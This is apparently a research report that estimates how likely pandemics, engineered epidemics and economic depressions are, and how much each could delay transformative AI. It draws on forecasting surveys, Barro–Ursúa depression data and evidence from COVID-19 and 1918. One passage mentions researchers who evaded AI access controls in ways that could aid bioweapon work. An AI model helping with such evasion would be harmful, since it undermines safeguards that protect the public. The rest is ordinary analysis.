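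Before they saw the results, these forecasters put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. The definition was slightly wider than in the earlier survey because it also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. The estimate from the 15 people who had predicted the trial best fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

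In the two surveys, experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test and overestimated how much it would help a beginner with lab work. The second mistake seems more relevant to the risk, because an attacker has to do that work. But the trial used models from the summer of 2025, which are now well out of date, and it tested only novices. AI might help trained biologists more. The forecasters put the risk at 0.7% when asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group.

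The forecasters also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In the first round, a quarter of them gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more. Their answers moved closer together after they saw the trial results and one another's forecasts, though this may be partly because people followed the group.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses a simple model based on past cases and expert judgment to estimate the annual probability of an epidemic, counting only those caused by lone attackers. The estimate rises from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI helps with planning attacks and also raises the share of science graduates able to make a complex virus by ten percentage points. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report gave similar median estimates.

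That increase would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, or an average of 1.4 million deaths per additional epidemic. At that average, fewer than one in fifty of the additional epidemics could kill 80 million people. The probability of "a human-caused epidemic" is therefore far higher than the probability of a severe pandemic.

### How AI could raise or lower the risk

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect progress toward transformative AGI to make natural pandemics less dangerous and engineered ones more likely. Tabarrok explains the second effect by comparing AI to a tutor, who can do more than a manual because he can help a beginner fix mistakes, which is much of laboratory work. He cites a September 2026 report in which Anthropic described five cases of researchers using its models in ways that could help develop biological weapons. Some had evaded access controls and concealed parts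 of their work, but Tabarrok notes that nobody knows whether they intended to build weapons.

Scientists have already used AI to produce new viruses (Guerra, 2026, *Newly created viruses are a warning*), but experts quoted in *Bird flu poses bigger pandemic threat than AI-generated virus* (Pickover, 2026) think an existing virus is more likely to cause the next pandemic. Estimates support this view. The annual chance of a natural pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 is 0.8% or more, while most forecasters put the chance of even a much smaller human-caused epidemic below 0.8%.

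AI could also help to limit pandemics. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina argues in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) that it is changing both public health work and the systems that watch for new diseases. Earlier detection could save many lives. In Madhav and colleagues' simulation, the timing of public health measures and of vaccines was among the inputs that most affected the size of an outbreak. They describe two simulated pandemics in detail, with 12 million and 83 million deaths, and in both they assume that a vaccine takes 326 days to develop after detection. If AI shortened that time, some outbreaks that would have killed 1% of humanity would stay below that level, even if new viruses emerged just as often.

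However, discovering a vaccine faster helps only if people get it sooner. Tabarrok points out that this requires institutions to act quickly, and he doubts they will keep pace with the technology. An attacker does not need a regulator's approval or a factory that can supply billions of doses. Over the next few years, AI could therefore raise the risk from attacks before it does much to reduce deaths from natural pandemics.

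### A range for each severity

The surveys cover human-caused epidemics with at least 100,000 deaths, so estimating the risk of larger ones requires assuming what share would grow that large. Natural epidemics offer a rough guide. In the simulation by Madhav and colleagues, about 12% of years with more than 80,000 deaths have more than 80 million. On the curve from Marani and colleagues, only about 1% of epidemics that kill 100,000 people go on to kill 80 million. For a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, the shares are about 66% and 13%. Applying these shares to annual risks of 0.2% to 1.5% gives the human-caused column below.

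| Severity | Natural, per year | Human-caused, per year | Total, per year | Total over 3 years | Total over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least as deadly as COVID-19 | 0.8–3% | 0.03–1% | 0.8–4% | 2–12% | 15–56% |
| Kills about 1% of humanity or more | 0.1–0.8% | 0.002–0.2% | 0.1–1% | 0.3–3% | 2–18% |

The 1% a year that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use for a severe pandemic is therefore at the top of the range. It is defensible only for someone who accepts the simulation and expects AI to add substantially to the risk. Their 2% for a pandemic like COVID-19 is near the middle.

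Estimates for natural pandemics vary mostly because they depend on whether the small number of epidemics since 2000 is a good guide to the future, and on how far to trust a simulation that produces more large pandemics than the historical curve. The human-caused figures are much less certain, because natural epidemics may be a poor guide to a pathogen that somebody designed to kill. If half of all human-caused epidemics killed 1% of humanity, a 1.5% annual risk of a human-caused epidemic would add about 0.75 percentage points to the annual risk of a pandemic that severe, nearly as much as the highest estimate for natural pandemics.

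## How likely an economic depression is

Estimates of the annual probability of a depression range from about 0.3% to nearly 4%, even though economists have a longer record of depressions than epidemiologists have of severe pandemics. Most of the gap comes from differences in which countries the estimates cover, how deep a downturn must be to count, and whether wars are included.

### One depression in two centuries

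Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the rate of technology-slowing depressions at 0.5% a year, based on one such depression in about 200 years of American history. That was the Great Depression, which they note is the only slump of the past century in the developed world that people widely call a depression. They treat it as the country's only technology-slowing depression because American patent applications fell sharply during it.

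As with the 1918 influenza, one event is weak evidence of the true rate. The 90% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 2.4% a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise the risks of war, regulation and engineered pandemics for a world on the way to transformative AGI, but leave the risk of depression at its historical level. There is a case for raising that risk too, because an AI boom that ends badly could cause a slump by itself.

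Barro and Ursúa object to any estimate based on the Great Depression alone. The United States did well economically in both world wars, which were disasters for much of the rest of the world, so it has had unusually few economic disasters. They think this is mostly luck, and that the experience of comparable countries is a better guide to its prospects.

### Every large fall in output since 1870

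Their data on output cover 36 countries up to 2006, starting in 1870 where the records allow. That makes 4,653 annual observations, and in them Barro and Ursúa found the 152 falls of 10% or more. The countries spent 530 of those years on the way down from a peak to a low point. Dividing the number of falls by the number of normal years gives the chance that a country not already in a crisis will enter one:

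**152 ÷ (4,653 − 530) = 3.7% a year**

The average fall in output was 21% and took three and a half years. Forty of the 152 depressions hit countries that were fighting a war. Without those, the rate drops to 2.6% a year and the average fall to 17%. The other 112 include depressions in neutral countries during wars, because only combatants count as being at war. During the First World War, output fell by 15% in neutral Sweden and 19% in neutral Switzerland.

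The rate depends more on the depth of the slump than on war. It is 1.2% a year for falls of 20% or more and 0.5% for falls of 30% or more. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure therefore matches the international record for slumps slightly deeper than the American Great Depression. Applying 0.5% to all falls of 10% or more means assuming that they will be several times rarer than they were from 1870 to 2006.

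The length of a depression also matters, because AI companies could survive a short collapse more easily than a long one. When Barro and Ursúa smooth the data so that brief dips are mostly excluded, 70 of the 152 falls remain, and the rate is 1.7% a year. In *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues studied consumer spending in 24 countries with a model that lets a disaster unfold over several years. They estimate that the average disaster cuts consumption by about 30% and takes six years to reach its low point, so an average one starting in 2027 would still be getting worse in 2032. They also estimate that countries later recover roughly half of the loss.

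The 152 cases are also not fully independent, because depressions tend to come in waves. Of the 39 countries for which Barro and Ursúa list falls in output, 22 had one in the Great Depression. They list 27 falls around the First World War, 25 around the Second, and ten with low points in 1920 or 1921, possibly in part because of the influenza. Counting worldwide peacetime waves instead of individual cases gives only one or two since 1870, or 0.6–1.3% a year, depending on whether the slump of 1920–21 counts as a separate wave or as an after-effect of the war.

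### Banking crises and ordinary recessions

Downturns that follow a banking crisis are worse than most. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff compared severe crises, most of them since the 1970s, in *The Aftermath of Financial Crises* (2009). On average, output per person fell by about 9% over two years, and unemployment rose by seven percentage points over more than four years. In a later study of 100 banking crises, they found that countries took an average of about eight years to regain their earlier income. The typical fall in output after a severe banking crisis is thus close to the 10% line and much larger than in a typical recession.

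Ordinary recessions are far more common than depressions. NBER lists 12 American recessions that began between 1946 and 2026, so one began in about 15% of those years. Only four began after 1982, or in 9% of the years since.

The table converts these rates into the chance of at least one event over 3 and 20 years. The row on rich countries uses a count explained below.

| Event | Annual probability | Over 3 years | Over 20 years |
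|---|---|---|---|
| US recession, at the rate since 1946 | 15% | 39% | 96% |
| US recession, at the rate since 1983 | 9% | 25% | 85% |
| Fall of 10% or more in a given country, 1870–2006 | 3.7% | 11% | 53% |
| The same, without countries at war | 2.6% | 8% | 41% |
| Fall of 20% or more | 1.2% | 4% | 21% |
| Worldwide depression in peacetime, since 1870 | 0.6–1.3% | 2–4% | 11–23% |
| Fall of 30% or more; also Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's rate | 0.5% | 1.5% | 10% |
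| Fall of 10% or more in a given rich country, since 1948 | 0.3–0.4% | 1% | 6–8% |

### Which rate suits AI

Six of the falls since the Second World War were in Uruguay or Venezuela, where a depression would hardly affect AI. Most of the money for AI comes from a few American companies. The United States and China together account for more than three-quarters of net import demand for chips and other AI equipment (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). A depression in the United States, or one across most of the world, would therefore matter most.

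Barro and Ursúa count five falls in US output of about 10% or more since 1870, with low points in 1908, 1914, 1921, 1933 and 1947. That implies a chance of about 3% a year, close to the international rate. But the 16% fall that ended in 1947 probably came from winding down the war economy, and consumer spending hardly moved. In the slumps that ended in 1908 and 1914, output fell by only about 10% and consumption by less than 5%. Only the slumps that ended in 1921 and 1933 cut both output and consumption by more than 10%, and two in 157 years implies a chance of 1.3% a year.

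Defining a depression by output may still understate the danger to AI, because investment swings much more than output does. Barro and Ursúa point out that steep drops in investment partly shield consumers during American recessions. Spending on data centers is investment, so AI could suffer badly in a slump that most households would get through fairly easily.

Ordinary recessions are therefore worth including. If only one in twenty delayed an AI milestone past its forecast date, recessions, at 9–15% a year, would add 0.45–0.75 percentage points to the annual chance of derailment. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leave milder recessions out of their calculation, and their figure for depressions is only about 0.25%, after assuming that half do no lasting harm.

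### Whether central banks have made the old data obsolete

Rich countries have had very few depressions since 1947. Barro and Ursúa list six postwar falls in output among the 21 rich countries in their sample, and two of these were the American and British slumps that ended in 1947. The other four, in Finland, Iceland and New Zealand (twice), give a rate of about 0.3% per country per year up to 2006. Greece had a depression after 2008, and output in Britain and Spain fell by about a tenth in 2020, so the rate up to now is at least 0.4%. A pandemic caused the two 2020 cases, so anyone who estimates pandemics separately should leave them out here.

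Before 1948, the same 21 countries had 39 falls outside the two world wars and the Spanish civil war, a rate of well over 2% per country per year. One explanation for the improvement is that governments learned to stop bank runs. Barro and Ursúa link the American slumps of 1908 and 1914 to banking panics. The Federal Reserve, which can lend to banks that run short of cash, opened only in late 1914, and federal insurance of bank deposits followed in the 1930s. Governments also tax and spend far more now, which steadies incomes when private spending falls.

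Central banks and deposit insurance may not prevent another depression. The Federal Reserve already existed during the downturns of 1921 and 1929, and nearly all the crises Reinhart and Rogoff studied happened in countries with modern central banks. Deposit insurance protects bank depositors but not the owners of bonds and private loans, who now supply part of the money for AI.

The small number of depressions since 1947 could also be partly luck. If depressions struck each country independently at the old peacetime rate of 2.6% a year, the 21 rich countries should have had about 32 between 1948 and 2006, so the four they had would be convincing evidence that depressions had become less likely. But if depressions mostly arrive in worldwide waves, at the upper estimate of 1.3% a year, there was a 36% chance of no wave between 1948 and 2026. The postwar record shows that isolated depressions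 have become rare in rich countries, but it is much weaker evidence that another global one is unlikely.

### What an AI crash would do to the economy

Base rates don't account for the unusual size of the AI boom in 2026. A crash could reduce spending because households would feel poorer and buy less, and companies would stop building data centers.

Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), an American think tank, estimates both effects in EPI's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S*, using data up to the end of 2025. He starts from the price of shares relative to company profits. Investors were paying about $40 for each dollar of annual earnings, more than in 1929 and more than at any time except around 2000. A return to 30, slightly above the average for 1989–2019, would be a fall of a quarter. The rest of the calculation is short:

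- Households own about $40 trillion in shares, so a fall of a quarter costs them $10 trillion.
- Each dollar of lost share wealth reduces consumption by about two cents, which comes to $200 billion.
- That is about 0.65% of GDP.

Bivens estimates that this loss of wealth would be about half as large, relative to the economy, as the one in 2006–09. Half of the earlier loss was in housing, which affects spending at least twice as much per dollar as shares do. He concludes that a fall in share prices alone probably would not push an otherwise healthy economy into recession.

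For investment, Bivens counts the kinds of spending that AI is likely to raise, such as computer equipment, software, research and data center construction. These added 0.76 percentage points to American growth in the first half of 2025, compared with about 0.4 points in an average year from 2007 to 2019. AI might therefore explain about 0.35 points, or less after subtracting imported equipment. Rounding generously, he puts the two effects together at nearly 1% of GDP, and he thinks losing both quickly could be close to enough to cause a recession. Other business investment was already shrinking.

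The investment part of that estimate is out of date. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh expects the United States to spend more than $10 trillion on data centers and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, an average of about 3.6% of GDP a year, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局*. If all of this spending stopped within a year, and a third of it would have gone on imports, the economy would lose about 2.4% of GDP in investment and, on Bivens's figures, 0.65% in consumption. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected the American economy to grow by 2.3% in 2027, so a loss of about 3% would instead shrink it by just under 1%.

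That would be a recession, but far from a depression. People who lost their jobs or orders would also spend less, which might double the loss. For output to fall by 10%, however, the total loss would have to be about four times the direct one. A fall in share prices could not reduce output that much by itself either. If American households cut their spending by two cents for each dollar of wealth they lost, consumption would drop by only 2.6% of GDP even if all their shares became worthless.

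An AI crash would almost certainly have to spread through lending to cause a depression. Bivens contrasts the crash of 2000–01, when shareholders had financed most of the boom and bore the losses, with 2008, when one borrower's default caused the next. In the data he used, companies were still paying for most AI investment out of profits, and he saw little sign of the 2008 pattern.

More recent figures are more worrying. Hyperscalers' share of new investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider fairly safe, rose from under 1% to 10% in two years, according to *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva, 2026). Georgieva, who heads the IMF, also warns that AI companies invest in their own customers. In a severe case, she writes, a market correction could spread through these indebted firms and on to foreign owners of AI assets. She does not estimate how large the damage would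 be.

### Current forecasts and crash scenarios

In October 2026 the IMF did not expect a recession. It forecast growth of 2.3% for the United States in both 2026 and 2027, and 3.1% and then 3.4% for the world, as Kurtenbach reported. Those figures depend on oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz resuming by March, and on the AI boom moderating rather than collapsing. Because the forecast is a central case with no probability of recession attached, the historical rate of 9–15% a year remains a reasonable starting point. It probably needs raising somewhat, because the IMF's economists also think the AI boom is offsetting damage from expensive energy, and the economy would lose that offset if the boom ended while energy was still expensive.

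The IMF also modeled an AI bust in the same month, in which AI falls short of expectations or AI companies earn much less than investors expect. American investment and Asian exports fall, share prices plunge and the dollar weakens. World growth in 2028 is up to 1.3 percentage points lower than it would otherwise be, 凤凰网 reported. The IMF said this was not a forecast and did not say how likely it was. If growth in 2028 would otherwise match the 3.4% expected for 2027, the bust could reduce it to about 2.1%.

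The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a milder scenario in December. It combines high energy prices with a sell-off in AI shares, which together lower world growth by 0.7 percentage points in 2027 and 0.6 in 2028, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OECD lifts 2026 global growth to 3.2%* (2026). The AI sell-off alone must have a smaller effect.

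None of these scenarios comes near a depression. In the severe scenario of the IMF's April *World Economic Outlook* (2026), an energy crisis lasts into 2027 and the world economy grows by about 2%, which the IMF considers close to a global recession. Even then, output per person would still rise slightly. In the Great Depression, it fell by more than a fifth on average in the 22 countries hit hardest.

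Some countries could fare much worse than the world average. South Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80% higher than a year earlier, and Asian economies that supply AI hardware would lose orders just as American investment fell. Inflation, which the IMF expected to be 4.7% worldwide in 2026, would also make it harder for central banks to cut interest rates as quickly as they did in 2008.

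### From a crash to a depression

Barro and Ursúa found that share prices fell in about three-quarters of the slumps for which they had data, but this does not mean that most crashes lead to slumps. In later work, they estimated that outside wartime, about one in five stock-market crashes (losses of at least 25% after inflation) came with a fall of 10% or more in output or consumption.

That is probably too high for the United States today. American shares lost more than a quarter of their value in 1973–74, 2000–02 and 2007–09, and none of those crashes led to a depression. Three cases are too few to rule out a one-in-five chance, because even at those odds, three crashes in a row would pass without a depression about half the time. But in the later two, the government and the Federal Reserve also showed how much they were willing to do to support the economy.

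Suppose there is a 30% chance of such a crash by the end of 2029. If one crash in five led to a depression, the chance of a depression caused by a crash would be 6%. If one in twenty did, it would be 1.5%. Other causes might add half a percentage point. A range of 1–6% over three years is reasonable, with 2% as a central figure, because the IMF and OECD scenarios fall far short of a depression. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's rate gives 1.5% for the same period, so it is roughly right for the near future. An ordinary recession over those three years is more than ten times as likely as a depression.

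## What pandemics have done to research, chip supply and construction

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give an 18% chance of a severe natural pandemic by 2043 and a 5% chance that one delays transformative AGI past that year, so they expect a little over a quarter of such pandemics to cause that delay. They give a 3% chance of an engineered pandemic that kills about 1% of humanity, but a 5% chance that an engineered pandemic causes the same delay. Those two figures are consistent only if AI raises the risk of such a pandemic well above 3%, or if smaller engineered pandemics can also cause long delays.

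The paper lists five effects, from recession to lower research productivity, but offers little evidence on how strong each would be. The 1918 influenza and COVID-19 provide some evidence.

### Output and invention in 1918

Barro, Ursúa and Weng (2020), in *The Coronavirus and the Great Influenza Pandemic*, collected influenza death rates for 48 countries and compared them with economic growth in the 42 that had output data. The First World War ended in the year the pandemic peaked, so they also included each country's combat deaths. They could separate the effects of influenza and war because many countries had the influenza without the fighting.

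In the influenza pandemic of 1918–1920, each 1% of a country's population that died was associated with a fall of about 3% in output per person. The pandemic killed an estimated 40 million people, or 2.1% of humanity, which implies a fall of 6% in the typical country, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 11%. The data were not enough to determine whether countries later made up the loss.

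The United States lost only 0.5% of its population, so the same relationship predicts a fall in output of about 1.5%. Output actually fell by 12% between 1918 and 1921, most steeply in 1921, long after most of the deaths. Barro and colleagues conclude that the influenza was probably not the main cause, although Barro and Ursúa had earlier thought it likely drove that depression.

Monthly figures support the later view. *What Happened to the US Economy During the 1918 Influenza Pandemic?* (Velde, 2020) reports that industrial output fell by 20% between July 1918 and January 1919, then recovered almost at once. Factory employment in New York State dropped by 4% in October, at the epidemic's peak, and recovered in November. It then fell by 8% between December and June, as the country moved from wartime to peacetime production. Business failures kept declining throughout. Velde attributes most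 of the recession to the end of the war. Investors weren't frightened off either, since the Dow Jones index rose by 10.5% in 1918 and 30.5% in 1919, according to the economics site VoxEU.

Patents give a rough idea of what happened to research. In *Lockdowns and Innovation*, Berkes, Deschênes and colleagues (2020) counted successful patent applications from 50 large American cities for every month from 1910 to 1926. They added up each city's days of school closures, bans on gatherings, and quarantines, counting a day with all three as three days. They then compared the 18 cities that reached 90 days or more with the other 32.

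Long restrictions do not appear to have harmed invention. Patenting in those 18 cities did not differ significantly from the rest during the pandemic, and from April 1919 it was 7–12% higher. The two groups had followed similar trends before the pandemic, and the result barely changed when Berkes and colleagues left out any single city. The gain was about 20% for patents with several inventors and 6% for those with one. They suggest that restrictions kept firms and research teams together by limiting disruption and uncertainty, though they could not test this directly.

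This design compares cities with one another, so it cannot measure how much the influenza reduced invention everywhere. Patenting had been falling since early 1917, probably because of the war, but it rebounded sharply in both groups of cities in October and November 1918, close to the peak in deaths. Peace may explain part of the recovery, but the influenza still seems unlikely to have caused a large and lasting drop.

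The restrictions were also mild by later standards. School closures were the most common, and no city closed all non-essential businesses, whereas many governments did in 2020. The disease itself kept more people from work than the restrictions did. Bodenhorn (2020), in *Business in a Time of Spanish Influenza*, found that widespread sickness led some firms to close voluntarily and left others short of staff.

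### Scientists' time and money during COVID-19

The average scientist's working week fell from 61 hours before COVID-19 to 54 in April 2020, according to *Quantifying the Immediate Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientists* (2020). Scientists lost more research time than teaching or fundraising time. The effect varied widely, and 18% of those surveyed worked longer hours than before.

In *Loss of New Ideas*, Gao, Yin and colleagues (2021) repeated the survey in January 2021 with 6,982 senior scientists in the United States and Europe. By then the scientists were working only 2.2 hours a week less than before the pandemic, and they had published only moderately fewer papers in 2020 than in 2019. New projects had fallen much further. Scientists who did no COVID-related research started 36% fewer, a drop of about one per person from the usual three a year.

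Closed laboratories don't seem to explain the drop, because it was about the same in nearly every field, including those that need no laboratory. Gao and colleagues suspect the lack of face-to-face contact and the general strain of the pandemic. In publication records, they found that new partnerships between authors were about 5% less common on papers unrelated to COVID-19, with a larger decline in the second half of 2020. But their evidence is correlational, and their survey did not record who had been ill, so they cannot separate the effects of the disease from those of the lockdowns.

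If AI researchers had lost the same share of new projects as the scientists surveyed and never made up for them, they would have lost about four months of new work. The actual loss was probably smaller, because AI researchers can run most experiments from home and much of the leading AI work takes place in companies, while the survey covered university faculty and other heads of research groups.

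Research spending in OECD countries grew by 2% after inflation in 2020 and by 4.7% in 2021, according to the OECD (2023). It had been growing by about 5% a year before the pandemic. In an earlier release, the OECD said the 2020 recession was the first global recession on record in which research spending did not fall. Spending did fall in some places, including by 2.3% in the European Union. In China it grew by 10.2%, although government spending on science and technology fell by 6%, according to the South China Morning Post's *China sees slower R&D growth in 2020* (2021).

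Governments paid for some of the growth in research spending. Public research budgets in the OECD rose by 15% after inflation in 2020, and stimulus money raised the US federal government's research commitments by 18%, the largest one-year change since 1963, according to NCSES, the American statistics agency for science. But companies paid for most of the American increase. Total US research spending rose from 3.09% of GDP in 2019 to 3.36% in 2020, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Increased by $72 Billion in 2021 to $789 Billion* (2024). Business funding accounted for 0.20 points of that 0.27-point rise, and federal funding for 0.06.

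The companies that kept spending on research were mostly those whose sales held up. Renault cut its research budget by almost a quarter, while Tesla, whose revenue grew by nearly 30%, raised its budget by about 10%, according to *Research intensity up as COVID-19 infects corporate R&D spending*, an article from the news service Science|Business. Drug companies had vaccines to develop, and technology companies had millions of new remote workers to supply. Another pandemic would protect AI budgets in the same way only if it increased demand for what AI companies sell.

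### Chip factories and the chip shortage

COVID-19 did not reduce investment in chip factories. Chip sales, as counted by the Semiconductor Industry Association, grew every year from 2019 to 2022. So did capital spending at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips:

| Year | World chip sales | TSMC capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $412 billion | $14.9 billion |
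| 2020 | $440 billion | $17.2 billion |
| 2021 | $556 billion | $30.0 billion |
| 2022 | $574 billion | $36.3 billion |

People working and studying at home bought laptops, monitors and game consoles, and cloud companies bought servers. Stimulus payments and near-zero interest rates helped buyers pay for them. TSMC expanded because it expected the demand to last. A pandemic that left people poorer without sending them home to work might have had the opposite effect.

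Covid-19 and the measures against it stopped some plants, mostly those that package and test chips, which need more workers than the factories that make the chips. King Yuan Electronics, a large testing company in Taiwan, halted work for two days in June 2021 after an outbreak among its migrant workers. It then kept many of them in quarantine and expected to lose about a third of that month's output. In Malaysia, a major center for packaging, the government limited factories to 60% of their staff that summer, and outbreaks closed several plants. Ford stopped making pickup trucks at its Kansas City plant for a week in August because it lacked a part from Malaysia.

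These stoppages lasted days or weeks, but the chip shortage lasted from late 2020 until about the middle of 2022, and into 2023 for carmakers. It lasted longer mainly because of demand. Carmakers had canceled chip orders in the spring of 2020, and when car sales recovered sooner than they expected, chipmakers had already given the capacity to electronics companies. A US Commerce Department survey published in January 2022 found that the typical buyer needed 17% more chips in 2021 than in 2019. The typical buyer's stock had fallen from 40 days' supply to less than five, so a short stoppage in Malaysia could halt an assembly line in Missouri.

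Some causes of the chip shortage had nothing to do with COVID-19. A winter storm cut power to chip plants in Texas in February 2021, and a fire damaged a Renesas factory in Japan a month later. Chinese companies had also been stockpiling chips because of American sanctions. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right that the pandemic disrupted chip supply chains for years, but their list of causes leaves out the surge in demand, which probably mattered more.

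The chip shortage hardly affected AI developers. The chips that carmakers lacked were mostly cheap, older designs, and AI companies could outbid most other buyers for advanced ones. Data center revenue at Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, more than tripled from $3.0 billion in the year to January 2020 to $10.6 billion in the year to January 2022, though part of the increase came from buying the networking company Mellanox.

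### Data centers and AI in 2020 and 2021

Construction suffered more directly. In April 2020 Facebook, now Meta, cut its planned capital spending for the year from $17–19 billion to $14–16 billion, mainly because stay-at-home orders had slowed its building work. It spent about $15.7 billion that year, around $2 billion less than the middle of its original range, and about $19 billion in 2021. A few months of lockdown therefore postponed perhaps a tenth of the company's yearly investment, and it caught up afterwards.

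AI research did not visibly pause during the COVID-19 pandemic. OpenAI published GPT-3, then the largest language model, in May 2020. That is weak evidence of resilience, because OpenAI had probably finished most of the work before the lockdowns began. Later results are stronger evidence. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a 2020 contest in predicting protein shapes, and in 2021 OpenAI released a model that wrote computer code. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI companies at about $94 billion in 2021, more than twice the 2020 figure.

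Nobody knows how AI would have developed without COVID-19. Low interest rates and the move online may have sped it up by more than the lost working hours slowed it down. At most, we can conclude from the evidence that any net delay was too small to detect, probably a few months at worst.

### A pandemic ten times deadlier

By Madhav and colleagues' figures, a pandemic that killed ten times as many people as COVID-19 killed directly in 2020 and 2021 would kill about 1.4% of humanity. That is above the 1% threshold for a severe pandemic and below the 2.1% that Barro and colleagues give for the 1918 pandemic.

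The relationship they found for 1918 would probably understate the economic damage of a pandemic today. It implies that COVID-19 should have cut output by less than 0.5%, but world output fell by about 3% in 2020. Most of that loss came from lockdowns and from people avoiding shops, travel and work. A deadlier disease would give governments reason to impose stricter measures for longer, and people would stay at home even without orders.

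Deaths among researchers would seldom stop a research program. In 1918, influenza and pneumonia killed about 300,000 more Americans between the ages of 20 and 60 than usual, or 0.56% of that age group, according to Velde. If an AI company depended on ten people and a pandemic killed 2% of working-age adults, the company would have an 18% chance of losing at least one of the ten and a very small chance of losing several. At a death rate of 10%, the chance of losing at least one would be 65%. Companies also document their methods and share many of the same ideas, so they could replace most individuals within months.

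Absences disrupt work more than deaths do, because many more people fall ill, care for relatives or stay home out of fear than die. In 1918 the United States ran on coal, and miners could not work from home. Velde quotes Federal Reserve reports that the influenza cut anthracite output by 250,000 to 300,000 tons a week and forced some mines to close. Many miners in the Kansas City district missed one or two weeks of work, and some could not manage their old jobs when they returned. But the shortage was brief, and Velde found no sign that it spread to the rest of the economy.

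American planners in 2006 assumed that up to 40% of workers might be absent during the worst two weeks of a severe influenza pandemic. Fear could raise that figure. In a survey that Balicer and colleagues published the same year, only 54% of 308 health department employees in Maryland said they would probably report for duty in an influenza pandemic. Such surveys may exaggerate absences, because people cannot know in advance how they will behave.

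Advanced chip plants would be especially exposed. Taiwan made 92% of the world's most advanced chips in 2019, according to an industry figure that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite in their discussion of war. They point out that other factories would have no free capacity and that moving a chip design to a new plant takes years. They also say that an invasion could stop Taiwan's plants, among other ways, by leaving them with too few skilled staff or by cutting off gases, spare parts and technical support from abroad. A pandemic could do the same.

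Data centers need fewer people, but they still need some. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 chips in 2024, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them from hardware faults. Software handled nearly all the restarts, but someone eventually has to replace the broken parts. Data centers also depend on the power grid, which needs its own control room staff, repair crews and fuel deliveries.

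Nobody has run a modern chip plant, power grid or AI data center through months of mass sickness, so predictions about what would happen rely on reasoning alone. New construction would probably stop first, then deliveries of new chips, and finally the operation of existing data centers. AI companies could therefore keep training models for some time.

### Whether COVID-19 is a useful guide

COVID-19 is probably a poor guide to the effects of a severe pandemic. It killed mostly old people, so technicians and engineers could keep coming to work at fairly low risk. The influenza of 1918 killed many healthy young adults, and a disease like that could leave a control room without enough staff even if its death toll were no higher than COVID-19's. Effective vaccines also arrived within a year of COVID-19's discovery, and governments could borrow trillions of dollars at almost no interest.

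Outside estimates put the cost of training GPT-3 at only a few million dollars, so a delayed building site could not have held it up. In 2026 the leading AI companies' plans depend on hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of new data centers, which makes them far more sensitive to construction delays like Facebook's in 2020. Supply failures could also spread from one supplier to another. Overtime and stored parts can cover a short absence, but after several months a chip plant may run out of a component whose maker has closed because its own supplier has closed.

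The main reply is that rich countries would protect these sites first. Few people are involved, and governments and companies have already shown how. Chinese authorities let the memory chip maker YMTC keep operating in Wuhan while the rest of the city was locked down in early 2020. The chipmaker SMIC kept its Shanghai plants running through the 2022 lockdown by having staff live on site. In New York, 37 grid operators moved into temporary housing at their control centers in spring 2020 to avoid catching the virus at home.

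Geography might also help. Australia kept the influenza out during 1918 with a strict quarantine, and when the disease arrived the next year it killed 0.3% of the population, compared with 0.7% in New Zealand, according to Barro and colleagues. Taiwan, also an island, avoided large COVID-19 outbreaks until May 2021. A successful quarantine there would protect the world's most important chip plants, as long as ships could still bring in materials and take out chips.

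This reply is convincing for sites that are already running. It is weaker for construction, which needs thousands of workers who come and go, and for distant suppliers. The American government can guard a data center in Indiana, but it has little control over a chip-packaging plant in Malaysia, where vaccines may arrive later. AI companies would also have to compete for protected workers and electricity with hospitals and with food and water suppliers. Workers living on site may also leave to be with their families if the disease is deadly enough.

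A pandemic that killed about 1% of humanity could plausibly delay AI development by roughly six months to two years, mainly through late construction and chip deliveries. This range is a judgment, since no study has estimated the delay. If the disease killed several percent of working-age adults, the delay could be much longer, because measures to protect workers might fail. A twenty-year forecast often has enough slack to absorb a delay of a year or two, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reasonably assume that only about a quarter of severe natural pandemics would cause a derailment by 2043. The share would be much higher for a forecast with only a few months of slack, if the pandemic struck well before the milestone was due.

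## What past slumps did to research and computing

In most past slumps, companies cut construction and equipment far more than research, and the leading technology of the day kept improving. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect a depression to harm AI more than those slumps harmed earlier technologies. They support their one-in-two chance of derailment with only one set of figures, counts of patent applications during the Great Depression.

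### Patents and research in the Great Depression

According to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, American patent applications fell by more than 40% and did not regain their earlier peak until the 1960s. The annual counts in the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office's *U.S. Patent Activity* (2008) nearly match this. Applications for patents on inventions fell 37%, from 89,752 in 1929 to 56,558 in 1933. They recovered a little, then fell again from 1939, but did not drop more than 40% below the 1929 level until 1941, when the country was preparing for war. They first exceeded the 1929 figure in 1965.

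Measured by patent applications, the Great Depression was the only slump that badly hurt American invention. Applications fell by 6% between 1892 and 1894, during the depression of the 1890s, and they rose every year from 2000 to 2003. The drop most like that of the Great Depression was 39% in 1861, the first year of the Civil War.

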